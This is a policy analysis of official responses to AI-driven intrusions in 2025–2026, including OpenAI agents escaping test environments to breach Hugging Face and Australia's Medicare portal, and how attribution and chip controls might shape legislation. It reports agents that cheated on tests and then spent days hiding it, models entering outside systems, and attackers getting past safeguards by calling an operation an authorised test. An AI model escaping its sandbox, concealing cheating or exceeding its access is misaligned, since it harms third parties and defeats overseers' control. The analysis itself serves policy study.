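Since November 2025, AI systems have broken into the computers of companies and government agencies, and officials have had to decide how to respond. These incidents are more direct evidence about AI than plane crashes and bombings are. None of them appears to have killed or injured anyone, so they are a poor guide to how strongly governments would react to a disaster. They are more useful for seeing which remedies officials think of first, and so far most of those remedies concern the companies that develop the models.

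### The incidents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign two months earlier. It said that Claude did most of the work with little human direction, and that the attackers got into a small number of their targets.

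That was misuse, since people chose the targets. Most of the 2026 incidents were closer to loss of control. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI researchers use to share models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion in mid-July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own agents were responsible, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a summary by the law firm Sparke Helmore.

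Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it.

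An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, early on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

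OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but it did not email the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government announced the breach later that month, and Coker (2026) reported the announcement on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

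Other developers had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a case at Meta in August, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported one at Google in September.

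OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It has since published a list of its agents' misbehaviour, which had reached 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

| Incident | Date and disclosure | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking campaign using Claude | Detected September 2025; public in November | Attackers entered a few of about 30 targets |
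| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026; public in September | Agent took non-public data; no sign that it reached patient records |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 2026; public the same month | About 700 agents helped to compromise the company's systems |
| Anthropic's tests | Public from 30 July to 9 September 2026 | Models entered outside systems in four cases; one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository |
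| Meta's test | Public in August 2026 | A model hacked another company |
| Google's Gemini | Public in September 2026 | The model hacked three companies |
| Gym-booking assistant in Australia | Public on 10 August 2026 | Agent removed another customer from a waiting list |

The gym case is trivial, but it got an official response. A day after the news report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, warned in a notice that agents may find shortcuts their users never approved, and pointed to its existing guidance on adopting agents carefully.

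### What Congress did

The Claude campaign led the House Homeland Security Committee to ask Anthropic's chief executive to testify, and a senior Anthropic researcher appeared at a hearing in December 2025.

Congress reacted faster to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

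One ground for such an order is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). A developer without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

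This bill matters more to the forecast than anything else Congress did after the incidents. Supporters of chip controls often say that a government needs a way to stop a runaway agent and should put it in the hardware. Within days of a real loss of control, two legislators sought that power through a kill switch for models, and they gave the duty to developers. Within the previous two months, Huizenga's June text of the Chip Security Act had specified that nothing in it directed Commerce to require a kill switch in a chip.

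A developer's switch works only on copies of the model that the developer can reach, but the Hugging Face case didn't force legislators to think about any others. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu and Moran had probably started before OpenAI's announcement. If so, this is another case of a proposal that existed before the incident it was offered as a response to.

In August, 51 House Democrats signed two letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped their test environments (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). They also called for hearings. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called the decisions of the company's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI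 over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Senate Democrats were making a separate inquiry at about the same time (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

On 30 September, Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI", which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development.

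Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, thought the victims needed help. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system had directed the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to watch their networks properly, and he wanted better sharing of information about attacks. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, also describes the protection of government computer systems as one of the hearing's main subjects.

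None of this has produced a law so far. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice the day before the hearing, Toh (2026) urged Congress to look for systemic failures with regulation in mind, which suggests the discussion was still at an early stage. By then, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The suit, filed on 29 September, asked a judge to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called it meritless.

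### What Australia did

Australia has gone further than the United States. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a law that would set safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in the country, with a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models.

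The government also published and accepted all 18 recommendations from a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one recommendation, for a "failure to prevent" offence, that could frighten developers more than a fine would. A company would commit the offence if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. By accepting the recommendation, the government committed agencies only to considering the offence.

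The dates show that the breach was only part of the cause of all this. Albanese had promised mandatory AI standards on 15 July, four weeks before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach and eight weeks before it told anyone in Australia. He, Ayres and Charlton promised a framework to "keep Australians safe" in that day's press release, *AI in Australia's interests*. CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) reported that the government planned to pass the standards by early 2027.

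The breach seems to have changed the content of the planned laws. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, describes requirements about electricity, grid connections and water. By November the government was talking about model evaluations, incident reports and criminal law. Policy experts had predicted in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) that the breach might push the planned laws in this direction.

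Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor. It still led to a stronger version of a law that the government already wanted to pass, which counts against the sceptics who expect small incidents to lead to nothing.

Australia did not regulate computing hardware in response, though the government had an easy opportunity. When the news broke, OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships with planned data centres that were awaiting official approval, one of 612 megawatts in Sydney and one of 2,160 megawatts in Queensland. Officials could have made approval conditional on some means of monitoring or stopping agents there. Abigail Boyd, a Greens member of the New South Wales parliament who chairs an inquiry into data centres, came closest when she said that planning decisions should take account of the social harms of AI. But none of the measures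 in Xinhua's summary of the November announcement concerns data centres or chips.

Australia is a weak test of whether an incident leads to a chip mandate. It has no company that designs advanced AI chips, so it would have to persuade Nvidia to change its products for a fairly small market. The agents also presumably ran in OpenAI's own facilities, where an Australian hardware rule would not have applied.

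### Laws that came too early to be responses

Several other state laws were enacted close to the incidents but were not clearly responses to them. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face intrusion. But the state's regular legislative session ends on 31 May, so legislators had almost certainly voted on the bill before Hugging Face announced anything, though they might have had the Claude campaign in mind. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic described that campaign, but the legislature had passed the bill in June. California's SB 53 came before all of the incidents.

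The same goes for the Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in May 2025, six months before Anthropic's report. If it becomes law this month, it will follow a year of AI incidents, and people may well remember it as a reaction to them.

Some later measures are harder to classify as responses to an incident. The American AI Security Act and Newsom's order on a kill switch date from September 2026, and Cantwell's framework from October. Their drafters had surely heard about the Hugging Face incident, but the timing alone does not prove that it prompted them. The Commerce Department issued its June order against Anthropic because Amazon researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, but nobody had reported any harm. Counting the order would add one more response at the level of the model, and the only one that was legally binding.

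### Counting the responses

The table lists the official responses clearly connected to one of the incidents. "Sector" covers measures to protect the users or victims of AI systems, including government agencies.

| Response | Date | Aimed at | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| House hearing on the Claude campaign | December 2025 | Model | Inquiry |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Model | Proposed law |
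| Australian notice on Hugging Face | 24 July 2026 | Sector | Guidance |
| House Democrats' letters | August 2026 | Model | Inquiry |
| Australian notice on the gym case | 11 August 2026 | Sector | Guidance |
| Hawley's investigation | 9 September 2026 | Model | Inquiry |
| Senate Democrats' questions to OpenAI | September 2026 | Model | Inquiry |
| Australian taskforce and review | September 2026 | Sector | Inquiry |
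| Senate hearing on rogue AI | 30 September 2026 | Model | Inquiry |
| Australian regulator and standards | 10 November 2026 | Model | Proposed law |
| Australian criminal-law options | 10 November 2026 | Model | Proposed law |

Eight of the eleven official responses are about models and their developers, three are about a sector, and none is about chips or any other part of the computing supply. In its notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned businesses and agencies about the risks of capable agents. Neither the Meta case nor the Google case seems to have drawn an official response of its own.

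These are minimum counts, because other governments may have acted without much publicity. Some classifications are also debatable. The Senate hearing was partly about protecting utilities, and the House hearing was partly about cyber defence, so both could go in the sector row, but the count for chips would still be zero.

None of the eleven official responses concerned chips, which is evidence for forecasts that few such responses will. Suppose one person expects 30 percent of official responses to AI incidents to concern chips, and another expects 5 percent. If the responses were independent, the chance of seeing none about chips in $n$ responses would be $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the expected share. For eleven responses, that is about 2 percent under the first forecast and 57 percent under the second, so the result would be about 29 times as likely under the second.

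But the responses are not independent. Members of Congress read the same news about the same company, and the Australian measures came from one government. If there were only three separate decisions, one about each of the main incidents, the chances become 34 and 86 percent, and the evidence favours the second person by only 2.5 to 1. This lower ratio is probably closer to the truth. The evidence weakens the view that chip controls would be a common response, but does not refute it.

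### Did anyone use the incidents to argue for chip controls?

Supporters of chip controls had good opportunities to use the incidents, particularly in Washington. At the September hearing, Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were in a difficult position because slowing American developers could put the country at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, agreed that China would not pause. Supporters of chip controls point to this same gap in model-level rules, so someone could have proposed chip controls in response.

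According to Liu, the senators used the gap as a reason to be careful about regulating American companies. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that he doubted a government as controlling as China's would let rogue agents run loose. The proposals Liu describes cover liability, evaluation, monitoring and information sharing, and none would require changes to chips.

On 23 September, Senator Andy Kim joined Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren at a news conference on President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, where Senate Democrats were pressing the president over AI export controls (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). A week later, Kim was the senior Democrat at the rogue AI hearing, where he worried that many agent incidents never become public. He was well placed to connect the two subjects, but his reported remarks at the hearing do not mention chips.

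Supporters outside Congress were also still talking about smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September, presents location verification as a way to enforce export controls. In November, Newsroom America described the Chip Security Act as an anti-smuggling bill.

An official may have made the argument in a speech or an interview that attracted little notice, but it was not prominent in the main congressional responses. This is a little surprising, because advocates are expected to attach their proposals to whatever problem is in the news. They may not have needed to, since the bill already had a coalition built around China. Bringing in runaway agents might also have alarmed members who were happy to track exports but did not want controls on American data centres. Another possible explanation is that the incidents did not suit the proposal, because OpenAI knew where its chips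 were.

### Public opinion

There is little good evidence on whether the incidents changed public opinion. In June 2025, before any of the incidents, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Because concern was already rising, a further rise after July 2026 might be a continuation of that trend. To distinguish an incident's effect from the trend, researchers would need polls that asked the same question shortly before and after the incident.

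The evidence on public opinion is mostly impressions. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) described growing global unease after the hacking incidents. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the Australian government seemed to have decided that voters' concerns favoured action, even at the risk of a backlash from Washington. This is one observer's reading of politicians who were guessing at what voters wanted. It also concerns action in general, and voters who are angry with OpenAI may have no view on whether governments should require controls in chips.

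### From small incidents to a large one

The lack of a new law so far is only weak evidence about whether a major incident would lead to one. Less than five months have passed since the Hugging Face intrusion, while Congress took 16 months to require collision-avoidance equipment after the Cerritos air collision killed 82 people. A legislature might also adopt several remedies after hundreds of deaths, even if it would choose only one after a minor breach.

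The known incidents are also a biased sample, which is a more serious problem. They mostly involve models belonging to large American companies, and in several of them the developer itself found or explained what had happened. An incident is much more likely to become known when a company has logs and discloses their contents. Officials then have a company to question, which naturally leads to rules on companies. If an unidentified group ran an open-weight model on rented machines, the incident might never be recorded, or might be recorded as an ordinary cyberattack. The record therefore probably understates how often officials would look beyond the developer.

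Officials also never faced the situation in which chip controls would look most necessary. In the test cases, the agents appear to have been running on computers that the developer controlled or rented, so the developer could stop them and no government had to search for the machines. If an agent kept running somewhere unknown while hospitals were losing their systems, legislators would have to ask how to stop it, a question they did not have to answer at Hawley's hearing. They might find that a developer's kill switch was no help.

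However, the recent responses are a fairly good guide to how governments would respond to larger versions of the incidents so far, partly because they will shape later responses. Australia plans to establish its regulator in law in 2027. If an American company's agent then does serious damage in Sydney, a regulator with inspectors, reporting duties and fines will already be in place, and parliament's quickest response will be to give it more power.

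## How attribution would shape the response

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed that their models were behind most of the known incidents of 2025 and 2026, so officials rarely had to guess which company to question. After a serious attack, no one may come forward. Investigators would then have to find out whether AI made a material difference, which system was involved and who was responsible. They could answer one of these questions within days and still not have answered the others years later.

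### What the evidence can establish

To decide whether AI made a material difference, investigators have to judge what would have happened without it. This is easier in a cyberattack, where agents leave traces on the victim's machines. The log of the Hugging Face intrusion contained more than 17,000 events, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Hugging Face's investigation found that an autonomous agent was at work.

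After a biological attack, the best evidence might be a seized laptop containing the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. The conversations would show what advice the attacker got, but not whether they followed it or could have found it in a textbook. Lawyers would also argue about how much the chatbot helped, because the state laws on frontier developers define catastrophic risk by whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

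How confidently investigators can identify the system and explain what it did depends largely on what they can get access to. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three situations:

- A developer has the model's weights and training data, so it can test, for example, whether someone tampered with the data.
- A business that uses another company's model usually has logs, prompts and a record of the agent's actions. It can reconstruct much of what happened but cannot look inside the model.
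- An outside regulator may see only what went into the system and what came out. It would have to experiment on a substitute model, which gives much less certain results.

Some evidence disappears almost immediately, including the contents of the chips' memory and the exact text the model was working from. The developer may also update the model without telling anyone, so investigators who test it a month later may be testing a different version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that regulators have no standard procedure for getting evidence from a developer.

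Finding the person responsible is easiest when a company hosts the model, because its logs connect each request to an account. Even then, the victim doesn't know which company to ask, and the company doesn't know which session did the damage. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack and still couldn't name the attacker. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) points out that the attacker was identified only when Hugging Face's investigation converged with OpenAI's.

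The researchers propose a way to identify the account behind an agent while the agent is still active. The police, for example, would put a distinctive string such as "RMA-7T4Q19" in a message the agent was about to read, then ask AI companies to search their logs for that string within a short period. A match would identify the account. A careful criminal could have software reword incoming messages, so the researchers also designed markers based on information the agent needs for its task. Removing those would make the agent work badly.

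This method also works for open-weight models hosted by a cloud company, but not if attackers run the model on their own machines, because no company would have account records or logs. Investigators would have to find and seize the machines before the attackers wiped them.

An attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026 shows how little investigators may learn. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*). CyberScoop reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used open-source models, but Dream, the Israeli firm that discovered the attack, could not determine which model the attackers had used. Neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm who was behind the attack (Liu, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*).

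In November, Google attributed what it believed was the first fully automated cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. It based this on Russian comments in the code and did not name a group or a state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). An attacker could easily plant such comments. The hackers also combined frontier models with models they hosted themselves, so an AI company's logs would have covered only part of the operation.

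Even complete logs might not show who or what was to blame. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposal for keeping trustworthy records of AI agents, warns that after an incident involving several agents, "the record is produced by the suspects". It adds that a harmful act can be spread over so many interchangeable agents that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. The Hugging Face intrusion makes this a realistic problem for investigators trying to work out which agent did what. It matters less for legislation, because one company had launched all the agents in that intrusion.

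### What officials did in RAND's exercise

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has tested how people might respond to an AI attack before they know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. A total of 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

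In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who had done it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

In the first half, the players wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, such as one against Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a runaway AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so the players asked for faster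 ways to trace AI attacks.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and chose to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and the military, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is a control on computing, but it requires no new chip feature.

The players came closest to a hardware mandate when they discussed shutdown switches for robots and other connected machines. Some thought the switches would have to be physically built in, and players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. The capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list include no controls in AI chips, although the players were facing a runaway AI and had to consider how to prevent future attacks.

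This is only weak evidence about what Congress would do. The players had no time to prepare, and they discussed options their fictional staff had given them. They were also advising a president during the first days of a crisis, whereas legislators would probably write a chip mandate months later. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. Exercises like this are good for discovering what officials would need to know, but four runs are too few to estimate how often they would choose a particular policy.

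RAND Europe has since used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In their scenario, criminals exploited one fictional model, so the exercises are less useful for studying an attack of unknown origin.

### The anthrax letters

Congress legislated in response to the anthrax letters of 2001 long before investigators knew who had sent them. The letters, sent to two senators and several media organisations in September and October, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The notes carried the date of the 11 September attacks and the words "Death to America".

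President George W. Bush and other senior officials said publicly that they suspected al-Qaida. Others suspected Iraq, partly because experts had told newspapers that only a government laboratory in the United States, the former Soviet Union or Iraq could have coated the anthrax spores so well. Whitehair reports in *U.S. Under Anthrax Attack; Bioterror Source Unknown* that further tests did not find bentonite, a mineral Iraq had used in its weapons programme.

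By 26 October, senior FBI and CIA officials believed that an extremist inside the United States was probably behind the anthrax attacks, according to The Washington Post's *Anthrax from within?* (2001). Whether the culprit was domestic mattered a great deal for the government's response. A domestic culprit would have meant a familiar kind of criminal investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions* observed.

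Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act the same day. Among other things, the act made it a crime to possess dangerous biological agents without a peaceful purpose and barred certain people, such as fugitives, from having them at all. On 12 June 2002 he signed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which required laboratories to register if they possessed or used listed pathogens. Until then, federal rules had covered only transfers of those pathogens, under a provision that Congress passed in 1996 after a former member of a white supremacist group obtained plague bacteria by mail. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* dates the regulations under the 2002 law to February 2003.

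Investigators were still years from identifying a culprit. In August 2002 it became widely known that they were interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. They later cleared him because he had never had access to the batch that the mailed anthrax came from. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) records that they considered more than 1,000 possible suspects and spent over 600,000 hours on the case.

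In 2007, new genetic tests led investigators to a flask belonging to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the same laboratory. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to seek charges, and the department concluded that he had acted alone. But a review by independent scientists, summarised in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), found that the scientific evidence could not prove where the anthrax came from. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the review committee's chair said the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but "not as definitive as stated".

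If Ivins was responsible, the 2002 law did not fit the case very well. Registration might expose a secret stockpile, but Ivins worked at a government laboratory that was allowed to hold anthrax. The government addressed the risk from trusted insiders later. In January 2009, less than six months after Ivins died, Bush ordered a review of laboratory security, including how laboratories vet their staff. *Competing Responsibilities*, by AAAS, AAU and APLU, which represent American scientists and universities, lists the accusation against an Army researcher among the reasons for further reviews. Stricter physical security rules for the most dangerous pathogens followed in 2012.

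Legislators could act so early because they knew what the weapon was, even though they did not know who had used it. By late October 2001, officials had identified the anthrax as the Ames strain, which laboratories around the world kept for research. That was enough to argue that laboratories should have to register their pathogens. After an AI attack, investigators might similarly establish that someone had used an open-weight model without finding out who, and Congress could then restrict such models. Legislating on AI would be much harder if nobody knew whether the attacker had used it.

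This precedent favours rules on models somewhat more than rules on chips. The new registration rules covered the pathogens but not the equipment for growing and drying them, and AI chips are more like the equipment. But anyone can copy an open-weight model, so it can't be locked up and counted like flasks of a pathogen, and legislators who wanted something to register might choose chips instead. The response may also have been unusually fast, since Congress was already working on security legislation because of 11 September.

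### How blame leads to a remedy

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in response to the Hugging Face intrusion, arguing that unsafe tests had let the company's agents reach other people's systems. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety.

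Bonta wants an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Counting this lawsuit, nine of the twelve known official responses to the incidents of 2025 and 2026 concern developers. Bonta blames OpenAI's conduct, so it makes sense for him to ask a court to change it.

Other findings would lead to other remedies. The table gives a plausible first response to each finding and the circumstances in which chips might come up.

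| Finding | Likely first remedy | When chips might come up |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal used a hosted model | Prosecution and stricter checks on users | Rarely, because the company can close the account |
| A criminal ran an open-weight model privately | Prosecution and limits on releasing such models | If the attack needed many chips, especially smuggled ones |
| A foreign government was responsible | Sanctions, retaliation or tighter export controls | If that government used American chips |
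| A developer was negligent | Lawsuits, fines and compulsory testing | Rarely, if the developer could stop the agents itself |
| An agent kept running and nobody could stop it | Emergency shutdowns, then rules on containing agents | Almost immediately, because officials would be looking for the machines |

A finding that a foreign government was responsible would best suit the bills Congress is already considering. Politicians who blamed China for an attack could present chip tracking as a response with little explanation. But the government would have other options. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains that a Chinese state contractor had used to scan networks and hide hacking traffic. The seizure required no new law and interfered directly with the group's operations.

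A finding that AI acted autonomously is less helpful to supporters of chip controls than it sounds, because there can still be people to blame, as there were in the attacks on Taiwan and Hugging Face. Reports described the Taiwan attack as autonomous or nearly so, but people had chosen the targets and goals, as Kevin Surace, a security executive, pointed out in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*. The attackers had also got past the model's safeguards by describing the operation as an authorised security test. OpenAI did not tell its agents to break into Hugging Face, but it launched them and reduced their safety restrictions for a test.

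### Whether uncertainty leads to broad rules or to delay

Supporters of chip controls could argue that uncertain attribution helps their case. If officials don't know which model an attacker used, a rule aimed at one developer may miss the problem, but chip controls could still apply because almost any large AI operation needs advanced chips. Uncertainty could also make controls less likely, because Congress might wait for the investigation while each party insisted on the explanation that suited it.

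Two of the 2026 incidents fit the second argument better. Within two days of OpenAI accepting responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress had introduced a kill switch bill. After the Taiwan attack, investigators could not identify the model or the culprit. Lee wrote in late September that nobody had taken concrete measures against the growing use of Chinese AI in hacking. But the incidents took place under different governments, and neither is known to have hurt anyone.

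When people are dying, uncertainty about the culprit may make officials act faster. That seems to have happened in 2001, and RAND's players said not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them more aggressive. So a deadly attack would probably still lead to legislation even if the attacker were unknown, as long as investigators could identify the kind of weapon used.

It is less clear that the legislation would cover chips. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the attacker used a hosted model, a 30 percent chance that the attacker ran an open-weight model on untracked chips, and a 20 percent chance that no AI was involved. Stricter rules for AI companies would mainly help in the first case and chip tracking in the second, while better defences for hospitals and power companies would help in all three. Officials who wanted a measure that made sense whatever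 the investigation found would therefore start with defences, as RAND's players did.

These odds would change as the investigation went on. If every AI company searched its logs and found nothing, officials could rule out a hosted model, assuming that the searches were reliable. The chance that the attacker had used untracked chips would then rise to

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.2} = 60\%.$$

If AI companies' searches found nothing but would miss one hosted attack in five, the probability that the attacker ran the model on their own hardware would rise to 50 percent. The argument for chip tracking could therefore become stronger while the attacker remained unknown. However, this depends on AI companies everywhere cooperating, and Lee says that Chinese developers do not report criminal misuse of their models. Officials might not be able to tell whether an attacker used a foreign company's service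 or ran a model on their own hardware.

If investigators went long enough without attributing the incident, legislators might blame the lack of records. They could make AI and cloud companies keep detailed logs for longer, which would require no new hardware. They could also require chips to keep signed records of the work they do. Company logs would be cheaper and would cover most users, so chip records would be worth adding mainly to catch people who run models on their own machines, but those people would also have the best opportunity to tamper with the records.

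## Whether chip controls could prevent a repeat

Chip controls work best against people who use thousands of chips, such as a company secretly training a new model. Someone who runs a model on private machines needs few chips, so if Congress mandated controls after a biological attack, they might do almost nothing to prevent another one. They could do much more against an AI agent that had escaped its operators, but only if most of the chips it could reach already had a suitable feature.

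### Training a model and running one

To run a model at normal speed, a server has to hold all of its parameters in fast memory. If the model has $N$ parameters and the server stores each one in $b$ bits, the weights take up

$$M = \frac{N b}{8} \text{ bytes}.$$

A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each needs 500 GB of memory to store its weights. A common type of server holds eight H100s with 80 GB each, or 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB of working memory.

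Models of this size are already in circulation. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports 1 trillion parameters. The model uses only 32 billion of them for each piece of text, but it might need any of the others for the next piece, so they all have to be in memory. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At 4 bits per parameter, that takes 1,400 GB, which requires three of the older servers. But newer chips have more memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300s hold more than 2,000 GB, so one current server is enough for Kimi K3 as well.

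Training is completely different. A standard rule of thumb is that it takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the total was about

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}.$$

An H100 might perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in practice. At that speed, the eight-chip server that can run Kimi K2 would take about 30 years to train it, while 2,000 chips would take about six weeks. Training a model at the $10^{26}$-operation threshold in the American state laws would take about 32,000 H100s three months. Those chips would draw more than 20 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from an electricity company.

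The computing needed to adapt an existing model is much closer to what running it takes than to what training it from scratch takes. Someone who retrained Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens of specialised text would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the data Moonshot used to train it, and proportionally less computing. Retraining takes more memory than running the model, but it requires far less hardware than a frontier developer's cluster.

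Small attackers are hard to catch with rules about computing power because they may need few chips. A server of eight H100s has about 1 percent of the processing performance that the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access counts as "significant". The attack on Taiwan's government used at most eight agents at once, which one server could probably run. Even 700 agents, the number that helped compromise Hugging Face, might not need many chips. If one server could run 50 agents at a time (an invented figure), 14 servers would be enough, and together they would reach about a seventh of the threshold.

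Secret training is an easier target, though it may be getting harder to detect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines training runs spread over many sites instead of one large data centre. It concludes that location checks could rule out such runs if manufacturers built them into a high enough percentage of chips. Regulators could find the sites from the chips' reports. They would also be warned if thousands of chips stopped reporting at once, although if only eight stopped, it would look more like a broken server.

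### What the available controls can do

Location checks are the most developed chip control. According to *5G CATS* (2026), existing schemes only report whether a chip is inside its authorised region and leave enforcement to the exporter, the regulator or physical inspectors. The paper proposes hardware that could also act against a chip outside that region.

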